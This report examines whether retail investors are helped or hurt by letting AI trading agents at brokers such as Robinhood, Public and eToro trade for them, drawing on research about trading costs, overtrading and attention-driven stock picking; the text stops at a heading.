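# Will delegating trading to AI agents help or hurt retail investors?

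## What handing trades to an AI agent involves

A retail investor is a private person trading their own money, as opposed to an institution such as a fund or bank. To buy or sell shares, they need a broker, a firm that takes customers' orders and passes them on for execution. For most of the industry's history, customers decided on each order themselves and placed it by phone or, later, through a website or app. In 2026, several retail brokers began letting customers connect an AI trading agent to make these decisions for them. The agent is a program built on a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that reads market data, decides on trades and sends orders to the broker. At some brokers, it can do this without the customer approving each order.

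Delegating trades to an AI agent could help or hurt ordinary investors. They often lose money by trading too much, buying whatever is in the news and holding on to stocks that have fallen. An agent might avoid these habits, or it might pick them up from its owner's instructions and act on them faster, even while the owner is asleep. The outcome depends largely on what the products allow, what they cost and what the investor would otherwise have done with the money.

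### From an instruction to a filled order

Robinhood, a large US broker known for its phone app, lets customers have an AI agent trade for them. One sample instruction in its *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price drops by 2% or more in a day. To use it, the customer first opens and funds an agentic account, a separate brokerage account in which an AI agent may trade, and links it to an AI service such as Claude or ChatGPT. The link uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model request actions from an outside service. Through this link, the agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place orders only in the agentic account.

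These actions are called tool calls, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists them. Suppose the stock closed at $50 yesterday and now trades at $48.90. The agent requests a quote and receives the current price and the previous close. The model calculates a fall of 2.2%, which meets the condition. The agent then requests the portfolio to see whether the account has $100 to spend, and checks whether Robinhood trades this stock in fractions, since $100 buys slightly more than two shares. Another call simulates the order and returns any warnings. If the owner wants to approve trades, the agent stops here and shows the order. Otherwise it places the order, Robinhood passes it to a trading firm that fills it, and the owner gets a notification on their phone.

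That is five tool calls for one purchase. There will usually be many more, because a language model does nothing between prompts and other software has to keep prompting it to check the price. The model also has to decide what the instruction leaves open, such as whether to buy another $100 if the stock is still down 2.2% at the next check.

Public, a New York broker, has the model settle such questions in advance. According to Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, the customer types an instruction, the model asks about anything unclear and turns the answers into confirmation screens, and the customer reviews and confirms them. After that, Public does not alert the customer or wait for approval before a transaction. Public's *Agents* help pages describe an activated plan as deterministic, meaning that it runs the same way every time, although the conversation that produced it is not. Public's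 model therefore interprets the instruction before any money moves, whereas an outside agent connected to Robinhood may interpret the same words again on every run.

### Four degrees of delegation

AI trading agents differ widely in how much control the owner gives up. With *advice only*, the software analyses and recommends, and the customer places the order. The crypto exchange Coinbase has an in-app product of this kind, which it describes as a registered financial adviser. In March 2026, several of the big US brokers had gone no further than this. *eToro Lets Investors Delegate Trades to AI Agents* (Kirui, 2026) reported that Interactive Brokers, Charles Schwab and Fidelity were exploring agents mainly for research.

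With *approval of each trade*, the agent prepares the order and the customer accepts or rejects it. Robinhood's built-in agents start out in this mode. With a *standing rule*, the customer sets an action and the condition that triggers it, and the software carries it out unattended. Public's agents work like this. With an *open mandate*, the customer states an aim and perhaps some limits, and the agent chooses what to buy, how much and when. For example, one of Robinhood's sample instructions, which names no stocks, is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry.

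The boundaries between these arrangements are loose in practice. eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* describes an agent that a developer built while testing the company's product. The agent tracks the VIX, an index of how much volatility option traders expect in US stocks. It moves into defensive holdings when the VIX is above 25 and back into shares when it is below 20. The timing is a standing rule, but if the agent also picks the defensive holdings, that choice is an open mandate. At Robinhood, the customer can switch approvals off at any time, which leaves a closely watched agent unattended without changing its instructions.

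How much the owner delegates affects how to read the evidence. When a standing rule loses money, the owner's idea is mostly at fault, so research on how people trade is the better guide to such rules. An open mandate tests the model's own selection. From here on, "mandate" means all the instructions, settings and limits that an owner gives an agent.

Older kinds of automated investing overlap with these products but differ from them. A robo-adviser puts the customer into a model portfolio, usually of funds, and keeps the proportions steady for a fee. It makes the decisions, but from a narrow menu that the firm has designed. A fixed trading algorithm is code written by a person, and it cannot respond to anything its author left out. Public's activated plans are similar, except that a language model helps write the equivalent of the code. In copy trading, an account reproduces the trades of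 an investor the customer has chosen. eToro built much of its business on copy trading, and its *Intelligence for Everyone* presents agents as the next layer. In July the company combined the two by letting investors build AI agents or copy them, according to FinTech Global's *etoro unveils AI-first app with proactive agent Tori* (2026).

### The products and who uses them

Public (2026) began admitting customers from a waitlist on 31 March and called itself the first brokerage to introduce AI agents for a customer's portfolio, though Kirui had reported eToro's gradual rollout five days earlier. Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May, and Coinbase followed in June. In August, the Munich firm Scalable Capital let European customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and claimed to be the first bank in Europe to do so (Fortune, 2026).

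All of these except Public's required some comfort with AI software. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, for which the customer picks a name, a model and a strategy. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, with a choice of two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Robinhood itself said only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. On the company's results call on 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev described agent trading inside the app as live but at an early stage. Loops, a feature for running an instruction repeatedly around the clock, was still labelled "coming soon" in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* at the end of October.

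| Product | Start in 2026 | Whose agent | What it can trade | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 31 March | Built in | Stocks, options, crypto | Customer confirms the plan; pause and delete; notice after each transaction |
| eToro Agent Portfolios | Late March | Customer's own | Holdings in a separate sub-portfolio | Minimum of $200; access key that works for that sub-portfolio only |
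| Robinhood, outside agents | 27 May | Customer's own | Stocks, with options added by July | Separate account; order previews; notifications; disconnect button |
| Coinbase for Agents | June | Customer's own | Crypto and crypto derivatives | Isolated portfolio or the main account, as the customer prefers; limits on trade size promised for later |
| Robinhood Agents | Announced 29 September | Built in | Trades from the agentic account | Separate account; approval of each trade on by default |

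Most of these controls either cap the money at stake or inform the customer afterwards. The separate account is the strongest, since an agent that misreads its instructions cannot reach the owner's retirement savings. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which helps in a dispute. But these controls do little to stop an agent from repeatedly making small, bad trades that it is permitted to make, and the brokers' terms make the customer responsible for the losses.

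Adoption has grown quickly from a low base. Robinhood had more than 70,000 agentic accounts in early July and more than 150,000 in late September, or about 0.5% of its customers. On the October call, Tenev said agentic accounts held more than $250 million and noted that every account starts at zero, so customers must have chosen to move the money in (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, a Chinese-language transcript). That is about $1,700 per account using the September count, though the true average is probably lower because customers will have opened more accounts in October. Robinhood's robo-adviser held about $5,600 per customer in April. The platform as a whole held close to $400 billion, so agentic accounts made up well under 0.1% of its assets.

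Roberts reported that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood announced that agents "use Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day", which is a count of tool calls, including price checks and account balance lookups. Spread over 150,000 accounts, 30 million calls make 200 per account per day, or roughly one every two minutes while the US stock market is open. That is plausible for software watching a price, but if every call were a trade, agents would be making 200 purchases and sales a day in an account with $1,700 in it. Robinhood did not give the number of orders alongside this figure, so it can't be used to work out how often agents trade.

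Public information about how customers use the accounts comes mainly from one company executive. Abhishek Fatehpuria, who runs brokerage products at Robinhood, told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use agents mostly for research and placed few trades. Others were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting several agents against one another. Overall, the publication judged that customers were experimenting with agentic accounts and keeping their main accounts as they were. At the May launch, Fatehpuria had mentioned people testing hypotheses and people rebalancing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). These customers were early adopters who could set up an MCP connection, and those who can open the agent with a button in the app may behave differently.

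### Costs, risk and skill

An *index fund* holds all the stocks in a published list, such as the 500 large US companies in the S&P 500, in proportion to their size. It doesn't choose among them and charges very little, often a few *basis points* (hundredths of one percent) a year.

Trading costs more than it appears to. A stock has two prices, a higher one for buying and a lower one for selling, and the gap between them is the *spread*. If a stock costs $50.02 to buy and sells for $49.98, someone who buys and immediately sells loses four cents a share, or 0.08%. An agent that did this with all the investor's money once a day for a year, or about 250 trading days, would lose about 20% of it to the spread alone, even if its choices were no worse than chance.

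*Commission-free trading* means that the broker charges no separate fee for an order, but customers still pay the spread. The Information explains that Robinhood earns money through *payment for order flow*: it sends its customers' orders to trading firms, which pay for them because they expect to profit partly from the spread. Revenue from customers' trading made up most of Robinhood's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

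Agents add costs of their own. Robinhood planned to offer the cheapest OpenAI model free until the end of the year and charge standard usage rates for the others. Its executives told Roberts that the cost of most transactions would be negligible. Optional data subscriptions for agents run from $5 to $30 a month after a free month. A $10 subscription comes to $120 a year, or about 7% of a $1,700 account, and an agent would have to earn that much before its owner gained anything from the data. This report therefore focuses on the *net return*, which is what remains after spreads, fees, model usage charges and tax.

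*Leverage* is investing with borrowed money, or with contracts such as options and futures that have a similar effect. An investor who puts in $1,000, borrows another $1,000 and buys $2,000 of stock loses 20% of their own money, plus interest, when the stock falls 10%. According to Public's *Agents* guide to money and risk, an agent uses borrowed money by default wherever the customer's account allows it, unless the customer turns this off for that agent.

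A high return does not by itself show that an agent chose well. Some of it comes from holding stocks at all in a year when stocks rose, or from holding a style of stock, such as recent winners, that happened to do well. This part is the *factor exposure*. What remains after removing it is *alpha*, which researchers read as a sign of selection skill. In the simplest version, with the market as the only factor:

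agent's return − cash return = alpha + beta × (market return − cash return)

Beta measures how strongly the agent's holdings move with the market. Suppose cash earns 4%, the market 12% and the agent 15%, and the agent's holdings have a beta of 1.3 because it favours volatile technology companies. The market beat cash by 8 percentage points, so beta accounts for 1.3 × 8 = 10.4 of the 11 points by which the agent beat cash. The remaining 0.6 points are alpha. The owner might have earned nearly all of the agent's return with an index fund and a little leverage, and in a falling market the same beta would have deepened the loss.

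### Better off than what?

Anyone who claims that an agent helped or hurt has to state the baseline, which is what the agent's result is compared with. Three baselines are in common use.

*What this owner would have done* is the baseline that most literally tests whether people end up better off than they would otherwise be, but it is the hardest to observe because nobody sees the trades a person did not make. *An index fund* is what almost anyone could have had for a tiny fee and no effort. *Cash*, meaning an interest-paying savings account or something similar, shows whether taking the risk paid off at all. An agent helps relative to a baseline when its net return is higher over the same period, and hurts when it is lower. A fair comparison also accounts for how much risk each option carried.

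Suppose an owner moves $10,000 into an agentic account for a year, and the agent earns 6% net. Over the same year, an index fund returns 10%, a savings account pays 4%, and the owner's own stock trading earns 2%. These figures are invented but plausible.

| Where the $10,000 came from | Its value had it stayed there | Its value with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own stock trading | $10,200 | $10,600 | +$400 |
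| An index fund | $11,000 | $10,600 | −$400 |
| A savings account | $10,400 | $10,600 | +$200 |

The agent made identical trades in every row. It left the owner who would otherwise have picked stocks on their phone $400 better off, and the owner who sold an index fund $400 worse off. An owner who took half the money from each would have broken even, so with these returns the agent helps customers as a group only if more than half of the money they move out of stock trading and index funds comes from stock trading. In a bad year, with the index fund down 15% and the agent down 12%, the owner who sold the fund would instead be $300 ahead, and the one who emptied a savings account would be $1,600 behind.

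The profit-and-loss display in a broker's app doesn't settle any of this, because it would show a gain of $600 in all three rows. It compares the account's value with the money paid in, as though the alternative were cash earning no interest.

The result therefore depends largely on which money customers are moving, and Robinhood's published totals do not show this. The small average balance and The Information's account of people experimenting suggest that customers are setting money aside to try the agent, perhaps money they would have traded anyway. If so, the comparison would favour the agent. The small sums would also keep the stakes low for now. On $1,700, the four-percentage-point gap in this example between the agent and the owner's own trading comes to $68 a year, a little over half the $120 annual cost of a $10-a-month data subscription.

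## Trading too much: what it costs people and whether agents do less of it

Overtrading is trading whose expected gain does not cover its cost. Suppose an investor sells $1,000 of one stock to buy $1,000 of another, and the two orders together cost $1. If the investor has good reason to expect the second stock to do $5 better, the switch is worth making. If there is no reason to expect either stock to do better, the investor has overtraded, even if the second stock later doubles. We can't tell from one trade's result whether someone overtrades, so we need averages over many trades or many people.

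Active investing means choosing investments in the hope of beating the market. Someone who does this by picking ten stocks and keeping them for a decade is an active investor but hardly trades. Rebalancing means trading to restore a chosen mix of investments. For example, an investor who wants 60% of a portfolio in stocks may sell some after a good year raises their share to 66%. This can be worth its cost even with no expected profit, because it brings the risk back to the level the investor chose.

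### What frequent trading cost households in the 1990s

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and those that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years, $10,000 grows to about $26,900 at the market's rate and to about $19,100 at the rate of the households that traded most.

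The households also held riskier stocks than the market as a whole, favouring small and cheaply priced companies. Such stocks tend to earn more over long periods, so adjusting for this makes the households' results look worse. In *The Lure of Trading?*, LeCompte puts the adjusted shortfall at 3.7 percentage points a year for the average household and 10.3 points for the most active fifth.

Trading costs explain most of the difference in net returns between households that trade often and those that trade rarely. Barber and Odean, quoted by Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha, report very little difference in returns before costs between households that turned over more than 8.8% of their stocks a month and those that traded infrequently. The frequent traders picked stocks about as well as the others but paid much more in trading costs.

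Barber and Odean attribute frequent trading to overconfidence, because people who overrate their own judgement expect gains from trades that offer none. Bonaparte and colleagues argue that frequent trading can be rational. A household might sell shares because it needs the money, and the trading cost is then the price of getting at its savings. For the owner of an AI agent, this dispute matters less than the fact that frequent and infrequent traders earn similar returns before costs. If an agent picks stocks about as well as its owner, whichever of them trades less will usually leave the owner with more money.

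### What trading costs without commissions

In the 1990s customers paid a commission on every order, but most big US brokers have since dropped it for stocks. Customers still pay the spread, which is tiny for large companies. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) found average spreads of about 1.6 to 2.0 basis points on the stocks that an AI model ranked highest. More than half of that list changed each day, and the paper concluded that even this much trading was affordable in such stocks. Buyers and sellers each pay roughly half the spread, so each dollar traded costs about one basis point.

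The average household of the 1990s would pay little to trade at these prices. It sold and replaced 75% of its stocks each year, which comes to $1.50 of trades for every dollar invested. Even at 0.05% of the amount traded, that would cost less than 0.1% of its portfolio a year.

But retail investors now trade more, and some of what they trade is far more expensive. The research firm Vanda counted $5.4 trillion of retail trading in stocks and exchange-traded funds in 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *From dabblers to day traders, individual investors’ impact on Wall Street grows*. That was nearly 47% more than in 2024 and the most since at least 2014. Vanda put retail options trading at about $650 billion.

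An option is a contract to buy or sell a stock at a set price before a set date. Its spread can be very wide. If an option costs $1.10 to buy and sells for $1.00, someone who buys and immediately sells it loses 9%, compared with about 0.02% for a large stock. *Losing is Optional* (de Silva, So and Smith, 2025) examines the options that retail investors buy just before companies announce their earnings. These investors lost 5% to 9% on average, and 10% to 14% when the market expected an especially large price move. They paid too much relative to the volatility that followed, faced spreads the paper calls "enormous" and were slow to react to the news. An agent could react faster, but it would pay the same spread on every order.

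### How retail investors can beat the market while many of them lose

Two findings seem to contradict this. *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (Welch, 2022) found that Robinhood's customers, taken together, had good timing and positive alpha from mid-2018 to mid-2020. They bought more stock during the crash of March 2020 and profited from the recovery. Vanda found that retail investors as a group outperformed SPY and QQQ, index funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, in 2025.

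Both results describe investors as a group. Welch had daily public data on how many Robinhood accounts held each stock, and built a hypothetical portfolio that gave the most popular stocks the most weight. As the UCLA Anderson Review explains, the data did not show what any individual held, or whether someone owned one share of a winner and a thousand of a loser. The most popular stocks were mostly those of big, heavily traded companies, so the hypothetical portfolio was fairly diversified, unlike the account of a customer who held only three of them.

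A crowd can also do well because a few large accounts do. If one investor with $91,000 earns 15% and nine with $1,000 each lose 10%, together they turn $100,000 into $112,750. That beats a market that rose 12%, although nine of the ten investors lost money. Adding accounts together hides trades that cancel out. If one customer sells Apple to buy Tesla while another does the reverse, the number of accounts holding each stock stays the same, but both customers have paid to trade.

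Welch and Vanda give good reason to doubt that retail investors as a group choose badly, but neither result shows that frequent traders earn back their trading costs. Barber and Odean's household data, though old, remain the better evidence on that. Similarly, if a broker announces that its AI-agent accounts together beat the market, most of their owners could still have lost money.

### Working out what an agent's trading costs

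The yearly cost of trading is roughly:

yearly cost = daily turnover × 252 × cost per dollar traded

Suppose one hypothetical AI agent trades 3.13% of its portfolio a day, counting both purchases and sales, and a busier one trades 9.05%. In a $1,700 account, about the average size at Robinhood, they would place $53 and $154 of orders a day. If trading costs five basis points per dollar traded, the first agent's owner would pay about 0.4% of the account's value a year (0.0313 × about 252 trading days × 0.0005).

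| Daily turnover | Value traded in a year, as a multiple of the portfolio | Yearly cost at 5 basis points | Yearly cost at 20 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13% | 7.9 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 9.05% | 22.8 | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 126 | 6.3% | 25.2% |

A cost of 20 basis points is plausible for shares in small companies, or for trading at night, when fewer people are trading and spreads are usually wider. Robinhood's planned Loops feature would let an agent trade overnight, and the company also plans weekend trading. An owner who asks for little-known AI suppliers and lets the agent trade at any hour could easily move from the third column to the fourth. In the US, selling within a year of buying can also mean a higher tax rate on any profit.

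The formula leaves out the charge for the model. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test these systems, notes that the effect of this charge depends on how much money the agent manages. A charge of $20 a month, or $240 a year, would be 0.24% of a $100,000 account, 2.4% of a $10,000 account and 14% of a $1,700 account. On the $1,700 account, the busier agent's trades add only $19 a year, but with both costs the agent would have to earn about 15% for the owner to break even and about 25% to match an index fund that returned 10%.

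Charging by use instead of by the month helps only if the agent doesn't run too often. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which AI agents traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days in early 2026. The system called the model 7.5 million times, or about 100 times per account per day. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per call, this comes to about $37 a year, or 2% of a $1,700 account, even if the agent never places an order.

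### How much AI agents trade

In tests, agents often trade far more than the two in the example. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a simulated $1 million each to invest in large US companies and let each adjust its portfolio daily for 44 trading days, from March to the start of May 2026. On an average day, the models traded between 49% and 99% of their portfolios.

| Model | Value traded in 44 days, as a multiple of the portfolio | Return before costs | Return after costs |
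|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9 | 14.8% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.8 | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.4 | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.6 | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 21.6 | 5.5% | 4.2% |

The index fund SPY returned 5.8% over the same two months. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max were slightly ahead of it before trading costs and behind it afterwards. These costs were only four to six basis points per dollar traded, but the models traded a lot.

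High turnover doesn't prove overtrading, though. Cai and colleagues also had the same models buy a portfolio once and hold it for the two months. GPT-5 did better by holding, returning 7.0%, but the other four earned more by trading daily, even after costs. This favours active agents, but the evidence comes from one run per model in a single rising market.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran a longer test with less encouraging results. Six models traded through three periods of US market history, each lasting most of a year or a full year, and could trade every fifth trading day. They made 9,101 trades. Wang scored each purchase by the stock's return relative to SPY over the next five trading days, and each sale by the relative loss it avoided. The average score was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, and about half the trades scored above zero.

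After 20 trading days, the stocks the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of SPY, and the ones they had sold were 0.94% ahead. Switching from the sold stocks to the bought ones therefore gained 0.07 percentage points, less than the two orders cost in Wang's simulation, which was at least 0.10 points. These trades fit the definition of overtrading if they are judged as stock picks. But some of them also moved money into or out of cash, which changes the account's risk and might be worth paying for.

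Costs have a similar effect on agents that trade cryptocurrency. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) compares five earlier agent designs by their Sharpe ratio, which is the return above cash divided by how much the returns fluctuate. Before costs, two of the five beat holding bitcoin. After costs of 0.1% of the amount traded, none did. The design that traded least traded 14 times its portfolio's value in a year and lost almost nothing to costs. The one that traded most traded 193 times its portfolio's value, and costs reduced its Sharpe ratio from 1.25 to 0.87.

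Some strategies can stay profitable despite high trading costs, up to a point. The system in *TradingMoE* (2026) trades 130% of its portfolio a day, on a measure that counts selling everything and buying replacements as 200%. It stayed profitable at trading costs of up to about 28 basis points, twice the limit for an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Above 30 basis points, every active strategy in the test trailed the Nasdaq index.

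How much an agent trades seems to depend as much on the task and the software around the model as on the model itself. In Wang's test, the small model Llama 3.2 3B made 1 to 20 trades per run, and usually bought one stock and kept it. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), which tested models on 598 upcoming earnings announcements, the same model bought before at least 589 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in one version of that test, traded on only 91. Better design can also reduce trading. The agent in *EvolveTrade* (2026), which revises its own trading policy from experience, had lower turnover than a plain tool-using agent in all six test periods.

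Language models can even trade too little. When stocks rise and an investor does nothing, stocks become a larger share of the portfolio. Earlier research found that about half of this drift remained in households' actual portfolios. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), nearly all of it remained when a model gave the advice, because the model usually suggested where to put new savings and seldom recommended rebalancing existing holdings. So these models have no built-in tendency to trade. A model asked for a retirement plan may leave the portfolio alone, while one asked for a new portfolio every day will often provide one.

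### Would an agent trade less than its owner?

One argument for agents is that people overtrade out of boredom or for the thrill of winning, and a program feels neither. The Daily Herald interviewed a high-school student who made $200 on his first options trade, with a stake of $148, and later lost $600 to $800 in a single month. An early win like that can tempt anyone to trade again, but it doesn't tempt an agent told to rebalance every quarter. The owner can also limit the number of orders per month, and software will enforce that limit more reliably than willpower.

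On the other hand, an agent removes the effort that used to slow people down. Someone with a job can't study the market every five minutes, and may lose interest. Andy Hu, a financial analyst in the same article, had not traded for two months after a fall in technology stocks. An agent on a repeating instruction would have kept looking for trades until he switched it off. Ordinary chatbots may also encourage trading, since retail trading rises when ChatGPT is available. Brokers earn more when customers trade more, so they have little reason to discourage it.

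Frequent checking can make even a small tendency to overtrade expensive. Suppose that one check in fifty leads to a pointless trade worth a tenth of the account. An agent that checks once a week makes about one such trade a year, which costs almost nothing. The same agent checking every five minutes while the US market is open makes about 390, which cost about 2% of the account a year at five basis points per dollar traded and about 8% at 20 basis points. For an owner worried about overtrading, how often the agent runs may therefore matter more than which model it uses.

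No broker has published figures that show whether agentic accounts trade more than their owners did before. On Robinhood's October results call, Tenev said that agent use and trading were both accelerating, according to the transcript in 金融界. That would happen even if each agent traded less than its owner had, because more customers were opening accounts. Agents may also be adding to their owners' trading instead of replacing it, since early customers seemed to be keeping their main accounts as they were.

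Comparing customers' trading before and after they started using agents wouldn't settle this either. Robinhood reported on the same call that its stock and options trading volumes had each grown by about 50% in a year, partly because it had gained market share. Agentic accounts hold too little money to explain much of that growth. If customers with agents now trade more than they did a year ago, the same may be true of customers without them.

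## Buying what is in the news: whether agents correct attention-driven choices

Attention-driven buying means buying a stock because news, a large price move or a ranked list drew the investor's attention to it. It often goes together with overtrading but is a separate habit, since someone who buys only one stock a year can still choose it because it was in the news.

The habit affects purchases more than sales because a buyer has far more stocks to choose from. Thousands trade in the US, too many for one person to compare, so buyers tend to consider the few they have recently heard about. Sellers mostly choose among the stocks they already own, and the median household in the discount-broker data from the 1990s held between two and three stocks.

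Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, describe buying as a choice in two steps. Investors first consider the stocks that catch their attention, then choose among them according to taste. If one company's shares have doubled and another's have collapsed, a trend follower may buy the first and a bargain hunter the second, but neither considers a company that had a quiet week.

### What people buy when a stock is in the news

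Nobody records what investors were thinking about on a given day, so Barber and Odean used three substitutes: unusually heavy trading in a stock, an extreme price change the day before, and a mention in the Dow Jones news feed. They then measured whether investors were mostly buying or mostly selling such stocks:

buy-sell imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

Customers of the large discount broker made about 69 purchases for every 100 sales in the tenth of stocks with the lowest trading volume relative to normal (an imbalance of −18%), and 184 for every 100 in the twentieth with the highest (+29.5%). They didn't need good news to buy, since they also made nearly twice as many purchases as sales of the stocks that had fallen most the day before.

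Customers of two other brokers behaved similarly, but 43 professional money managers leaned more towards buying when a stock was quiet. Barber and Odean suggest that professionals depend less on attention because they spend more time searching for stocks and use computers to narrow their choices. An AI agent could in principle give a retail investor the same advantages.

Buying a stock because it is in the news does no harm if the price is fair, but it can when many people buy at once and push the price up temporarily. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*, looked for this in the counts of Robinhood holders that Welch also used, from May 2018 to August 2020. Among stocks with at least 100 holders and a rising count, they classed the 0.5% with the largest percentage increases each day as herding episodes. There were 4,884 of these, or about nine a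 day. On average, the stock started the day with about 2,500 holders, gained 1,100 more and rose 14% in price, although about a third of the stocks fell sharply instead.

Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks did 4.7% worse than the market on average, and the shortfall was larger after bigger rushes. Barber and colleagues found an average shortfall of 1.8% for all stocks whose number of holders rose by at least 10% in a day, and 19.6% for the 45 cases in which it rose by at least 750%. These returns are measured from the close of trading on the day of the rush, so they exclude the gains some customers will have made by buying that morning and selling that afternoon.

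This is consistent with Welch's finding that Robinhood's customers did well as a group, because Welch measured all their holdings, while the herding episodes cover only sudden bursts of buying. The losses that followed those bursts appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion.

Robinhood's app caused some of this buying. Its "Top Mover" list showed the 20 stocks with the largest percentage price changes that day, with gains and losses mixed together. Most financial websites list the two separately and give gains more prominence. Robinhood's customers bought the big losers about as eagerly as the big gainers, while other retail investors much preferred the gainers. This difference could also arise if Robinhood attracts bargain hunters, but the list's size cut-off provides separate evidence of its effect. The list excluded companies worth less than $300 million, and stocks just above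 that line drew more new buyers than stocks just below it with similar price changes. The number of new buyers did not jump in the same way at $250 million, where the list had no cut-off.

Podcasts, like the app, drew investors' attention to particular stocks. Laudi and Wecks (2026), in *Do Podcasts Move the Stock Market?*, identified more than 100,000 discussions of individual stocks in investing podcasts and found that Robinhood's customers traded a stock more after a mention, especially on the day the episode was released.

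### Why an agent might search better, and why it might not

A computer can compare the price, size and profits of every listed company in seconds, and it has a list of the day's big movers only if someone supplies one. If attention-driven buying happens because searching is difficult, an agent should be able to avoid it.

However, that argument applies to an agent that searches a database, and a language model asked which stocks to buy may not do that. It can instead give the names that its training makes most likely. Even if it is connected to a broker, it can look up the price of each company it has named without examining any others.

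Reading about every company would also cost too much for most owners. If an annual report runs to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for, and there are 4,000 companies, reading every report once would take 400 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million, that would cost $400, almost a quarter of a $1,700 account. An agent therefore needs some way to shorten the list before it reads anything, just as a person does.

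### What models buy when asked to beat the market

For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) have asked AI models for stock portfolios every day since August 2025. They recorded each answer before anyone could know how the stocks would do. This is a strength, because a model tested on earlier years may have been trained on data showing which companies did well.

The models were ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, according to *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the paper published by Altiorem. The researchers wrote prompts that imitated what an untrained household investor might type. From 22 August, they asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year. They also asked the models to actively manage an existing portfolio, starting with ChatGPT 5.0 on 23 September. In January 2026 they added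 a version with an instruction to keep the portfolio's beta, or sensitivity to the market, between 0.9 and 1.1. All the portfolios were hypothetical.

ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into one, the chip designer Nvidia. ThinkAdvisor, a publication for financial advisers, reported that ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated as the model managed it. Gemini recommended a median of only 4.5 stocks. On average, semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the AI portfolios. The average beta, a measure of sensitivity to market movements, was 1.6 when it wasn't limited.

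The companies that the models chose were also unusually prominent:

| | Companies in the AI portfolios | Average company in the full sample |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 156,800 | 16,500 |
| Market value, relative to the average | About 15 | 1 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The book-to-market ratio is a company's value in its own accounts divided by its value on the stock market. It is low for companies that investors expect to grow quickly.

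Carlin and colleagues conclude that the models choose stocks primarily by how much media attention companies receive. The averages in the table aren't enough to establish this, because large companies tend to get more coverage. The chosen companies had 9.5 times as many articles as the average company but about 15 times its market value, so they had less coverage relative to their size. A regression provides stronger evidence. It related each stock's share of the portfolio to its news coverage and found coverage to be a major driver. An experiment that changed only the amount of coverage a model sees about one company would be more convincing.

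### Whether the chosen stocks did well

Over six months, the AI portfolios beat the S&P 500 by a statistically significant 1.7 percentage points. When the researchers compared each stock with companies of similar size, book-to-market ratio and recent performance, the lead fell to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from luck. An investor who picked at random from large, fast-growing recent winners might have done about as well.

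The high beta supports the same conclusion. If the market beats cash by three percentage points in six months, a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 should beat the market by about 1.8 points without any skill in choosing stocks. The data are also more limited than daily collection suggests. The paper is dated April 2026, so only portfolios recommended by about the end of October 2025 could have six months of returns. Those portfolios all covered nearly the same period and held many of the same companies.

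Daily turnover in the actively managed portfolios ranged from 3.13% for ChatGPT 5.0 to 9.05% for Claude, the two rates used in the earlier cost example. If the researchers counted only purchases or only sales as turnover, the costs would be double those in that example.

But Altiorem's summary also gives an implied holding period of 1.30 days for Claude, which seems inconsistent with that turnover. Replacing 9.05% of a portfolio each day takes about 11 days to replace all of it. A 1.30-day holding period would require replacing about 77% a day, which at five basis points per dollar traded would cost roughly 19% of the account a year. Either the turnover or the holding period is wrong, or Claude kept a few large positions for weeks and swapped small ones in and out almost daily, which would lower an average taken across stocks. In that last case, turnover is the better guide to cost.

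A preference for famous companies exposes the owner to a different risk from the rushes on Robinhood. The losses after herding episodes came in small companies, where a crowd of retail buyers can move the price, and Nvidia is far too big for that. An owner who would have bought the day's top movers might therefore avoid a 4.7% loss on those purchases by letting a model choose, but they would take a concentrated bet on a few technology companies instead. If Nvidia fell 30%, a portfolio with 20% of its money there would lose 6% from that stock alone. An owner who would otherwise have held an index fund takes on the same bet but had no herding losses to avoid.

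### Why a language model might favour well-known companies

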